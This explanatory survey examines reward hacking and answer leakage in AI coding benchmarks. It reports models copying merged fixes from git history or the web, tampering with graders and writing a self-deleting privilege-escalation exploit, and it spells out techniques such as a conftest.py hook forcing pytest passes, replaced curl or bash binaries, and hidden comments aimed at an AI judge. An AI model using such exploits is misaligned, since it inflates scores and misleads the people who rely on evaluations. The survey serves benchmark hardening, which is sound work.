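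The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this behaviour developing during reinforcement learning on tasks built from GitHub repositories. Alibaba's Qwen team had removed remotes, branches and tags, the usual protection against reading future commits. Later in training, some agents began to use `git remote add` to reconnect the local repository to GitHub. Others used `git clone` or the download tool `curl` to get the history.

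The team kept the network on because agents need it to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. It added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to the task's repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. The agent then gets a message explaining why the command was blocked. After checking trajectories by hand, the team reported that the rule had effectively eliminated the reward hacking.

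The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on how the agent writes the command. A command that asks Python's package installer for a later release of the project would pass, because it contains neither a repository link nor any of those three words. The manual check is therefore reassuring about the model at that stage of training, but less so about a later model that learns another way to get the answer.

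Other teams were stricter. *CodeLift* (2026) disabled the network in training as well as evaluation. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the training environment intercepted attempts to fetch solutions and returned a warning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction on git commands, the model's score fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to exploit those commands, so trying to do so worked less well than ordinary problem-solving. The result comes from only one model, but it fits the view that agents learn such exploits from rewards.

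### Cursor's audit of 731 trajectories

To measure how common these lookups were, Cursor had an auditing model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero dates the audit to June 2026. The auditor judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It saw the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed.

In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the fixed source file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the git history, which Cursor's old images still contained.

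Cursor's headline figure of 63% has a different denominator because it is the share of *successful* runs in which the agent retrieved the fix. If the audited runs are the ones behind the model's published score of 87.1%, about 637 of the 731 passed, and the agent had retrieved the fix in about 401 of those.

Subtracting those 401 tasks leaves 236, or 32%, which understates how many the model could solve without looking up the answer. When Cursor ran the benchmark again in a sealed harness, Opus 4.8 Max still scored 73.0%, or about 534 tasks. Assuming it solved the same 236 again, it also solved about 300 others. Most of these must be tasks where it had looked up the answer the first time, so it often copied fixes that it could have written itself.

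Before the agent starts, the sealed harness deletes the git data and creates a new repository with a single commit, then restores the original history for scoring. It also blocks network access by default. All the agent's traffic has to pass through a proxy server, which only lets it install packages from an approved list of registries. Jain calls the proxy a "best-effort control", and the registries are a weak point because a public registry may offer later releases of the project the agent is working on.

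| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
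| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 Max beat Opus 4.6 Max on SWE-bench Multilingual by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the sealed harness, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, also fell in the sealed harness, from ninth to last among the 18 configurations Jain lists.

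### Does a lower score prove cheating?

Sealing a harness also blocks legitimate help, such as online documentation, and Cursor's version hides the project's past commits too. Some of the 14-point difference could therefore come from working without ordinary tools.

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark under the same restrictions, which is evidence against this effect being large. The evidence isn't conclusive, because newer models might make better use of documentation. The small drop is a little surprising, since Datacurve's judge found Opus 4.6 copying fixes from the git history in more than 12% of its SWE-bench Pro runs. Perhaps it could solve most of those tasks without copying, or Cursor's prompts made it less likely to copy.

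An Nvidia experiment, reported in *Shortcutting the Fix*, separates the two explanations better. The researchers removed all future commits from their images and ran three models on SWE-bench Multilingual, with the network on and with it off. They ran each version with and without an instruction to write an original solution. The table shows the share of runs that solved the task.

| Model | Network on | Network off | Network on, with instruction | Network off, with instruction |
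|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Agents that stayed online but had promised not to copy lost nearly all of their advantage, which suggests that the web had not mainly provided legitimate help. The test isn't perfect, because the instruction not to copy is broadly worded and may also have put agents off reading documentation. But the researchers also ran DeepSWE, whose original tasks leave much less to copy. With the instruction in place, turning off the network on DeepSWE raised two of the three models' scores and lowered the third by about a point.

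*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, examined how often agents needed the web access it had blocked. It reviewed 683 offline runs on tasks that no agent had solved acceptably. The harness had blocked a network request in 73 of them, but only 10 runs had needed outside evidence for a correct answer. In an earlier trial with web access, 26 of 85 runs had retrieved the original pull request. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested five configurations with and without network access. Four retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with access.

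Most of the drop is therefore probably due to agents losing access to answers. But the drop doesn't measure only inflated ability, because some SWE-bench Pro tasks are unfair. OpenAI found tests that require implementation details missing from the task description. An agent that has copied the human fix passes these tests, even though a good engineer could fail them. Sealing the harness removes those passes, which the agent had no fair way to earn.

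The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that hacking attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to work without stopping. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much lower rates for Claude. In SWE-bench Verified trials with web access, Claude models fetched the original fix in 4 of 445 trials, compared with 312 of 439 for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

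*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models, including Opus 4.8, on 20 hard tasks in a sealed, read-only environment, with three attempts at each. Nearly all the other models tried to find the answer, some by probing the blocked network or searching the whole disk. Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating, and he concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. That conclusion is too strong, given Cursor's 57%. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and agent software, so a rate from either one shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

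Cursor has commercial reasons to publish such a study, since it sells Composer 2.5 and Jain's post recommends CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, as a better kind of test. The post also gives no figures for how often human reviewers agreed with the auditing model. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't consider the model's standard score there reliable. A company trying to flatter its own model would be very unlikely to publish that. Bias in the auditing model also couldn't have produced the drop, because the comparison of scores doesn't depend on that model.

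### SWE-Bench Pro Verified

In September 2026 a team from East China Normal University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University released a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. Gui's survey of related work confirms that it removes leftover git objects, hidden tests and leaks in the task data. The details here come from a summary, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, on Daniel Vaughan's blog about OpenAI's Codex, and are less certain than figures from the paper.

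The team ran seven models under three conditions. The baseline was the unmodified benchmark. In the second condition, the team gave the agent a repository with a single commit, hid files that contained answers, replaced task names with anonymous codes, and blocked code-hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab. In the third, it kept these protections and repaired 102 faulty tasks, 75 of which had tests that were too narrow.

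| Condition | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.80% | 49.98% |
| Leaks closed | 57.32% | 49.11% |
| Leaks closed and tasks repaired | 59.51% | 49.93% |

This design shows the effects of closing leaks and repairing tasks separately, unlike Scale AI's V2, which made both changes in one release. GLM-5.2's score fell by more than 21 points when the leaks were closed and rose by about 2 when the tasks were repaired.

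In GLM-5.2's baseline run, the team found access to local answer files on 103 tasks and network leaks on 49, so a harness that only cut the network would have missed the larger group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed under the restrictions, which again suggests that they do little harm to an agent that isn't relying on leaks.

According to the blog, 186 of GLM-5.2's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, a net loss of 171 tasks. That doesn't match the blog's other figures, because a drop of 21.48 points on 731 tasks is a loss of only 157 tasks. The overall result agrees with Cursor's, but the exact counts need checking against the paper.

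### What each remedy costs

Blocking only GitHub is the mildest restriction, and it cuts off the site agents use most to find answers. Adams and colleagues found it effective on the SWE-bench family, even though some agents turned to other sites. It was awkward to run because the software that installs the agent and grades its work also downloaded components from GitHub. The block also stops agents from reading the source code of the task's dependencies, which developers routinely do.

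Denying all access except to an approved list closes many more routes, but some tasks can't work that way. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks drawn from the web library Requests because their tests call a public web service. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) excluded nine tasks, from Requests and two other projects, that were solvable with a connection but whose tests timed out offline whatever the agent submitted. Those nine are less than 2% of the benchmark, and an evaluator might keep some of them by reopening the network for grading after the agent has finished. Terminal-Bench is harder to cut off from the network because the agent itself has to download the video from YouTube to complete the *Zork* task.

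Scores from a sealed harness are also no longer comparable with most published scores. *XRepoSkill* (2026) gives this warning about its own SWE-bench Pro results, because the official images still had their history and network access.

An instruction is easy to add and doesn't restrict the agent's tools. Poolside's single sentence had only reduced the copying, but the Nvidia team's much longer version listed the forbidden sources and warned that any solution found by looking for outside help "will be DISCARDED regardless of its correctness". On SWE-bench Multilingual, attempts fell from 59–91% of runs to 9–14%. The warning may explain much of the drop, since METR's one-line requests had barely affected o3, while the threat of disqualification in the later replication did affect it.

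Instructions can also fail badly. Liu and Han relied on the prompt to keep agents offline until they discovered the 312 lookups, then enforced the rule at the network layer instead. An evaluator who relies on an instruction is partly measuring obedience. Adams and colleagues still see a use for one, because a clear rule means that a violation can't be attributed to a vague task, and the evaluator can fairly penalise it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) blocks the network and also tells agents not to search for known fixes.

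Judging trajectories works on tasks that need the web, because the evaluator can leave the network open and discard runs that copied an answer. But it requires paying for a model to read every log, and the verdicts contain errors. The Nvidia team took a majority vote of three judging models. The vote agreed with human reviewers about whether an agent had tried to cheat on 87.8% of runs, and about whether it had succeeded on 82.3%.

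Agreement about success was lowest, at 70%, when the network was off and agents had no special instruction. In nearly all the remaining "successes" there, the agent seemed to be writing the fix from memory, though people and models often disagreed about whether it was. No network restriction can prevent an agent from recalling a fix. Adams and colleagues add that a judge looks only for kinds of cheating its designers already know, so Poolside also keeps reviewing samples by hand.

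Benchmarks built from private repositories avoid public copies of the answers, so agents can use the web as they would at work, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the scores. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* shows that a company's own code isn't automatically safe. Superconductor built ten tasks from its own merged pull requests and found that agents had retrieved the real solution in 49 of 339 runs. In most of those 49 runs they used git, but in 12 they used GitHub's command-line tool or search.

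Superconductor cleaned the history, blocked GitHub and reran the affected configurations. It found no agents using the merged solutions in the reruns, although two tried to fetch more history. The previous leader, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in Cursor's software, dropped to eighth place.

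## Berkeley's audit of eight agent benchmarks

Most of the exploits described so far were found because a real model had used them. In April 2026, Hao Wang, Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, went looking for exploits before any model did. They had an automated agent search the graders of eight well-known benchmarks for faults, then ran exploits that collected points without solving any tasks.

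The team first described the work in a blog post. In May it followed with a paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, which covers ten benchmarks, including five of the original eight.

### High scores without solving a task

The news site Claw Times listed the April scores.

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Score without solving any |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in Python projects | 100% |
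| SWE-bench Pro | Larger changes to software projects | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Working at a command line | 100% |
| FieldWorkArena | Field work and business workflows | 100% |
| CAR-bench | Helping a user while following set policies | 100% |
| WebArena | Using websites | about 100% |
| GAIA | General assistance | 98% |
| OSWorld | Using desktop programs | 73% |

OSWorld's lower score of 73% reflects only the team's first attempt. In the May paper, the team reported exploits that worked on all 369 OSWorld tasks.

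The team's scanner, BenchJack, relies on an existing coding agent, which in the May paper was Anthropic's Claude Code. It works in three stages.

1. It reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks and maps every point where something the agent controls reaches the grader.
2. It compares those points with a list of known kinds of fault. Ordinary programs that search code for risky functions help with this. The scanner records each fault, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
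3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official start command, examines the tasks where it failed and tries to improve it.

The language model finds the fault and writes the exploit. The finished exploit often needs no model, because a small program can replace the model being tested and send prepared commands. This is why Floyd writes, in *Ten Lines of Code Scored 100%. One Agent Broke Eight Benchmarks*, that most runs on SWE-bench Verified never called a language model.

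BenchJack's rules are meant to keep the exploits realistic. An exploit can't change the benchmark before the evaluation starts, and it may use only information and actions that would be available to a tested model.

The team didn't always keep to these rules. WebArena stores the reference answers in files on the same computer as the agent's browser, which can open them. But some WebArena tasks use a language model as a judge, and on those the stand-in program also intercepted the calls to the judge and replied "correct", which a tested model can't do. A tested model could probably have passed most of these tasks by submitting the reference answer it had read, so the total may be about right, but the experiment didn't show that.

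### Seven recurring faults

Floyd counts seven kinds of fault that recur across the benchmarks.

1. The agent and the grader share an environment. Terminal-Bench's test script uses the download program `curl` to install a testing tool. The exploit replaces `curl` while the agent is working. During grading, the replacement installs a fake testing tool, which prints passing results and writes a 1 to the reward file.
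2. The agent can reach the answers. NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, keeps 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository.
3. The grader runs text from the agent as code. In one OSWorld task, the grader reads a desktop setting from the agent's virtual machine and passes it to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as a program. If the agent has stored a command in that setting, the command runs on the grading computer, where it can overwrite the scores of other tasks.
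4. The agent can give instructions to an AI judge. CAR-bench inserts the agent's reply directly into the judge's prompt. A hidden comment in the reply can tell the judge that the assistant followed every policy.
5. The grader matches text too loosely. On many tasks, WebArena checks only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply. A reply that lists every number from 0 to 999, along with "yes", "no" and a few similar words, passes many tasks that have a one-word answer.
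6. The scoring code skips the actual check, as in FieldWorkArena.
7. The grader relies on results that the agent can alter, as in SWE-bench Verified.

The May paper adds excessive permissions as an eighth class. These rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other faults worse. For example, AgentBench runs one of its graders with full administrator rights and access to the host computer's Docker controls, although the task only requires comparing database answers. An agent that exploits the third fault in that grader could take over the host computer.

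Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had already listed WebArena's string matching as a problem in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They also reported that an agent could pass tasks in another benchmark, 𝜏-bench, by doing nothing.

BenchJack recorded 219 faults in the ten benchmarks of the May paper. Most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The first and seventh kinds did the most damage, because one exploit could pass nearly every task without reading the task. The count of 219 is somewhat uncertain, because the team confirmed the faults that its exploits used, but many of the others rest on Claude Code's reading of the code.

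### An empty answer and a ten-line file

FieldWorkArena and SWE-bench Verified both gave the exploit full marks, but they need completely different repairs.

FieldWorkArena's grading function returns the full score if the last message in the conversation came from the assistant, whatever the message contains. The newsletter learnagentic reports in *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up* that sending `{}`, an empty data structure, was enough to pass all 890 tasks.

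The maintainer has to make the function compare the submitted answer with the correct one. Better isolation wouldn't help, because the same function would give the same score on a separate machine. A simple way to test the repair is to run an agent that submits only empty answers, which should score zero.

This function would also give full marks to a wrong answer from a model that wasn't trying to cheat. Models' scores could differ only if some runs ended without a reply, so any published ranking with a meaningful spread of scores probably came from other grading code. The exploit is therefore weak evidence that any published FieldWorkArena score was inflated.

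SWE-bench Verified does check the agent's work, but the agent can change the reported result through pytest, the tool that runs the tests for many Python projects.

1. The agent submits a patch that leaves the bug alone and adds a new file called `conftest.py` to the project's main folder.
2. The harness applies the patch and restores the test files it knows about. The new file isn't on that list, so it stays.
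3. Pytest starts and automatically loads `conftest.py`, which projects normally use for test settings.
4. The file installs a hook, a function that pytest calls whenever it records a test result. The hook changes every result to "passed".
5. The harness reads pytest's output, finds a pass for every required test and marks the task as resolved.

Running the tests in a fresh container doesn't stop this exploit, because the file is part of the patch that the harness has to apply. The grader would have to reject such files or read its results from somewhere the submitted code can't modify.

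The paper reports in one place that this exploit worked on all 500 tasks and in another that it worked on "almost all". The higher number is hard to explain because more than a third of the full SWE-bench set comes from Django, which runs its tests with its own program, where a pytest hook has no effect. The team may have used something extra for those tasks, but the paper describes a single patch for all the tasks.

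### Did ranked models use these exploits?

The audit doesn't show that any model on a leaderboard got its score this way. The May paper acknowledges this in its limitations section and adds that models might find some of the exploits hard to create in practice.

The 100% scores measure what a determined attacker can do with a grader, not how often an agent trying to fix a bug will attack the grader instead. CAISI found very few successful attacks of that kind in its old SWE-bench Verified logs, though newer models may behave differently.

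The team argues that the risk is real because models have cheated in similar ways without being told to. It cites four main pieces of evidence, which vary in strength.

The most relevant case is IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the human fix. On a set of 500 tasks, that would be about 100 of 407 passes. If the model could have solved none of those tasks itself, its score without them would have been about 61%. The model thus used an exploit to earn part of a published score on one of the eight benchmarks, although it used the git leak and not `conftest.py`.

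METR found direct evidence that o3 tampered with graders, but the tasks were METR's own. The paper says that o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs. For o3, that figure is accurate only on RE-Bench, and the rate on HCAST was far lower.

In the third case, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview couldn't solve a task directly, so it wrote a self-deleting exploit that gave it extra system rights. This suggests that at least one recent model could produce exploits as elaborate as Berkeley's, and that evaluators need to save the full trajectory because the evidence may be gone from the container by the end of the run.

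The last piece of evidence, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, doesn't support the argument. The Berkeley paper says the audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI's main complaint was that the tests rejected correct solutions. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it has nothing to do with models exploiting the grader.

### Ordinary bugs or bad design?

Some readers of the April post thought it had found little more than ordinary software bugs, since nobody had designed these graders to withstand an attack. They also argued that a dishonest developer can simply invent a score. That is true, but an honest developer's model can also cheat without the developer noticing.

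Floyd responds to the charge of sloppy engineering by noting that the same faults keep recurring. The researchers also think the problem is more fundamental than bugs in the scoring code, and Buntz reports that they blame a general failure to isolate the agent from the evaluation. Wang told him that software development used to include an explicit system design stage, which many agent benchmarks skip.

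An experiment in the May paper helps settle whether the faults were ordinary bugs, which patching should have fixed. The team had a coding agent repair each of the ten benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before repair | Tasks exploited after one round of repair |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
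| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but on six of the ten benchmarks, BenchJack found a new exploit that worked on most tasks.

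Terminal-Bench's repaired harness prints a random secret code before and after the test output, so that the agent can't forge the output in advance. The new exploit replaces `bash`, the program that runs the test script. The harness prints the first code, the fake `bash` prints a false pass, and the harness prints the second code. As long as the agent has full control of the container where the tests run, it can replace whatever program the next repair depends on.

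SkillsBench's repair deleted suspicious files only if they were below a certain size, so the new exploit padded its files with comments to exceed that size. SWE-bench Verified's repair rejected patches that touched `conftest.py` and several similar files, so the new exploit put its code in an ordinary file and added a line that made the project load it.

MLE-bench failed for a different reason. Its tasks come from past competitions on the data science site Kaggle, and the "hidden" test answers are part of data that anyone can download. The repair removed the answers from the container, but an agent with network access could fetch the original data and match the rows. (BenchJack's own instructions forbid downloading files to cheat, so this exploit is another doubtful case under the team's rules.)

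SWE-bench Pro received the most thorough repairs. The repaired harness blocks network access, saves the test output to a separate folder and interprets it outside the container. A new exploit still worked on 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%). It depended on Python tools, so its failure on the 465 tasks in other languages doesn't rule out an exploit written for them.

The paper concludes that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the grader reads data that the agent's side couldn't have produced. The results fit that fairly well, but they cover only ten benchmarks, and the same team judged both the design and the outcome, so the conclusion is a well-supported rule of thumb rather than a measured law. The flaw in FieldWorkArena's validator still looks like an ordinary bug. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers' explanation is much better than the critics'.

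### Repeated repairs and a checklist

The team continued with the four benchmarks where the first repair had cut the number of exploitable tasks by more than half. It alternated between BenchJack and the repairing agent for three rounds. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Zero here means BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit. A different attacker, or a better model running the same tool, might still find one.

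The team also reports no test of whether honest solutions still pass after its repairs. A low exploit rate is only useful if they do, because a grader that fails everyone can't be exploited. Some of the repairs could reject honest solutions. The first OSWorld repair automatically gives a zero on tasks where the expected answer comes from the agent's virtual machine, so an honest agent can't pass those tasks either. The SWE-bench Verified repair rejects any patch that changes `setup.cfg` or `pyproject.toml`, two common settings files that a real fix might need to edit.

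Another OSWorld repair can penalise honest agents but does little to stop cheating. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to declare failure. An exploit could pass these tasks by declaring failure immediately, so the repair required at least three other actions first. A new exploit passed 29 tasks by repeating a wait action until it met the requirement and then declaring failure. An honest agent that recognised an impossible task and declared failure immediately would now get no credit.

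The paper includes the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions for people designing new benchmarks. They cover, for example, whether the grader runs outside the agent's container, whether reference answers are absent from the agent's files, and whether crashed tasks still count in the total. The checklist also recommends running an agent that returns only empty responses, which would have exposed FieldWorkArena's fault in minutes.

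The team tested BenchJack but not the checklist by itself. They did not compare benchmarks built with and without the checklist, so the evidence for its value is how well its questions match the faults that the audit found. The match is close, which is expected because the team derived both the checklist and BenchJack's list of faults from earlier cases of reward hacking.

### Disclosure and the maintainers' repairs

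The May paper doesn't say whether the Berkeley team warned any of the benchmarks' maintainers before publishing the exploits, as security researchers often do to allow time for repairs. It presents the exploits in detail and acknowledges that people could use BenchJack to cheat on public leaderboards. As protection, it suggests that maintainers run the tool themselves and patch what it finds.

The team made the repairs in the table itself. The paper describes them as "merged or proposed" without specifying which were merged or where, so they can't be used to date a code fix in any official benchmark. Even if a maintainer adopted the first repair to Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench Verified, most of the problem would remain.

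SWE-bench Pro is the only one of the eight benchmarks with a clear later repair, Scale AI's V2, released about six months after the audit. V2 grades in a fresh container, which wouldn't by itself stop Berkeley's exploit because the exploit puts its `conftest.py` in the patch. V2's separate check for forged patches might stop it. It is unclear whether Scale AI added these defences because of the audit.

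The earlier git cleanup in SWE-bench Verified doesn't affect the `conftest.py` exploit. It is unclear whether the maintainers have since responded to the audit or changed how the harness reads test results.

It is also unclear whether the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, FieldWorkArena, CAR-bench, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld had advance notice, how they responded, or whether they have patched the official code. Some may have patched it without attracting much attention. Zhu and colleagues had already reported WebArena's loose string matching in 2025, and the Berkeley team could still exploit it in 2026.

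## An audit of five terminal-agent benchmarks and an automated way to repair graders

In June 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Fewshot published *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026), which describes a way to repair graders. The method also tests whether honest solutions still pass, a check the Berkeley team had not reported running. The paper reports an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line. Current models found exploits for 323 of the tasks, or 16%.

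The audit covered the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, two similar collections from other teams (Terminal-Bench-Pro and OpenThoughts-TB-dev), and SETA, which generates its tasks automatically. The rate for each benchmark comes from the same team's April 2026 paper, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues), which counted 331 exploitable tasks instead of 323.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Exploitable tasks | Rate |
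|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (original) | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |

The total of 1,968 counts some tasks twice, because the original Terminal-Bench shares 88 tasks with version 2.0 and 20 with OpenThoughts-TB-dev. There are 1,860 distinct tasks, which makes the June rate 17%.

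An October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports a much higher count of 409 exploitable tasks, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reports 47 of 89 tasks, up from 13 in the June paper. But all three papers report the same 3,632 successful exploit runs, and the October paper doesn't explain where the extra tasks come from, so its count is hard to rely on.

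The auditors weren't all outsiders, since two had connections to a benchmark they audited. Ivan Bercovich co-wrote both the June paper and the Terminal-Bench paper, and Yuzhen Mao, who joined for the October paper, is one of SETA's authors. These connections don't show that either of them controls the benchmark's code.

### How the team confirmed an exploit

The team gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task's instructions and asked them to pass without doing the intended work. Like Berkeley's scores, the rate therefore doesn't show how often models cheat unprompted. The models did much worse than Berkeley's scanning agent, probably because that agent had read the grader's code and they couldn't.

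More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, which the team then attacked more thoroughly. In this stage, 4,848 runs got full marks. A language model judged 3,632 of them to be exploits and the other 1,216 to be honest solutions, which the team excluded. This filter mattered most for Opus 4.6, which cheated successfully in 1,119 runs but solved the task properly in 1,027, despite being asked to cheat.

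The researchers also checked the first 49 tasks with at least one exploit by hand and found no false alarms. If 6% of the 323 exploitable tasks were false alarms, the chance of finding none in 49 would be about 5%. Up to about 20 of the 323 could therefore be wrong, or more if the first 49 weren't typical.

### Exploits that work on only one task

Most of the exploits in this audit attack the tests of a single task, whereas Berkeley's often worked on a whole benchmark at once. In 2,243 of the 3,632 runs, the solution passed the tests but contained no real logic.

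One task asked for repairs to a script that copies disk images. The agent replaced the script with a command that gives the original file a second name, and the tests accepted it because the contents under both names were identical. Another task asked for a program that reads diagnostic data from hard disks. The agent's program ignored the data and looked for words such as "healthy" and "failing" in the file names. As with FieldWorkArena, moving the grader to another machine wouldn't stop either exploit.

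Some tasks had several independent exploits, so blocking one would have left the others. In a SETA task about setting up a virtual display, agents passed with empty software packages, a dummy process, or a fake program that printed the three required screen resolutions.

According to Zhong and colleagues, the makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had run an exploit-seeking agent once over their tasks and reviewed the results by hand, yet at least 13 tasks remained exploitable. Catching exploits afterwards is also unreliable. Bercovich and colleagues tested a monitoring model at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results.

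### The hacker–fixer loop

The June method repairs one task at a time. It gives each of three roles to a separate model or a separate copy of the same model.

1. A solver attempts the original task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers leave the task out.
2. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the work. After a failure, it can read a summary of what it tried.
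3. If the hacker succeeds, a fixer studies the exploit and edits the tests or the files that build the container. It can also decide that the solution was honest and change nothing.
4. The solver attempts the task again with the repaired grader. If it passes, the software keeps the repair. Otherwise it discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The loop goes back to the hacker. It ends when all three attempts in a round fail, when the fixer has called three hacks in a row honest, or after ten rounds.

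On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash played all three roles. The researchers wanted to know whether this fairly weak model could protect a grader against stronger ones, so they gave the hacker an advantage by letting it read the grader's code for the first eight rounds. On one KernelBench task, the hacker used this access to slow down the reference instead of speeding up its own kernel, and the grader recorded a speedup of 93,862 times. No attacker found this trick in 49 attempts without access to the code.

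The fixers could also share repairs. All the defences in the final grader for one KernelBench task came from 13 other tasks.

Zeng and colleagues changed the method in two ways. Before the loop begins, their software moves the grader to a fresh container and copies over only the output files on a list, which the fixer can later shorten. Each repair must then pass three checks. A reviewing model looks for weakened tests, the new grader must accept a set of recorded honest solutions, and a solver must pass without seeing the grader.

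### One task from first exploit to last repair

In one SETA task in the October paper, the agent must fix a Python program that manages worker processes. When the program receives a shutdown signal, it should pass the signal to the workers, give them time to finish, and forcibly stop any that don't respond.

In the first round, the hacker's program wrote the expected shutdown messages to the log and got full marks, because the grader read only the log. The fixer made the grader check whether the processes had ended, and cut the list of copied files to the program itself. The new grader accepted all 13 recorded honest solutions, a fresh solver passed, and the software kept the repair.

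In the second round, the hacker's program rewrote the worker that was supposed to ignore the signal, so that it exited when it received it. The fixer added a check that this worker stayed alive until just before the deadline. The hacker then started fake processes with the workers' names in their commands, and after the next repair it generated scripts that imitated the workers' behaviour. The fourth repair ran the submitted program under a user account that couldn't change the original worker scripts. The next three attacks failed and the loop stopped.

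Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that had taken no part in the repairs, then attacked the repaired task with access to the grader's code. All three of its attempts failed, whereas all three had succeeded on the original task. It still solved the task honestly every time.

### Exploit rates before and after repair

In the June tests, the attacker was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash. It couldn't read the grader. For some attacks, the team gave it a description of an exploit that others had already published.

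| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploit | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hint | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solution | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench, published exploit | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, no hint | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest solution | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results come from a single task, but all the first-level tasks use the same grading code. Without hints, Claude Opus 4.7's rate also fell from 61% to 0%, so the repairs worked against more than just Google's models.

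The Terminal-Bench results cover 77 tasks and are much weaker. Humans devised all eight of the published exploits, and most remained fairly effective. The success rate of Berkeley's exploit, which replaces the download program `curl`, fell from 32% to 17%. The rate for a background program that waits for the test script and overwrites it fell only from 87% to 73%. These exploits depend on the grader sharing a container with the agent, which the June loop didn't change.

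The October version did change it, and its results against Opus 5 are better. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, repaired the Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra repaired KernelBench. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts before and after the repair.

| Opus 5's attempts | Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no hint | 69.9% → 12.1% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 93.1% → 0% |
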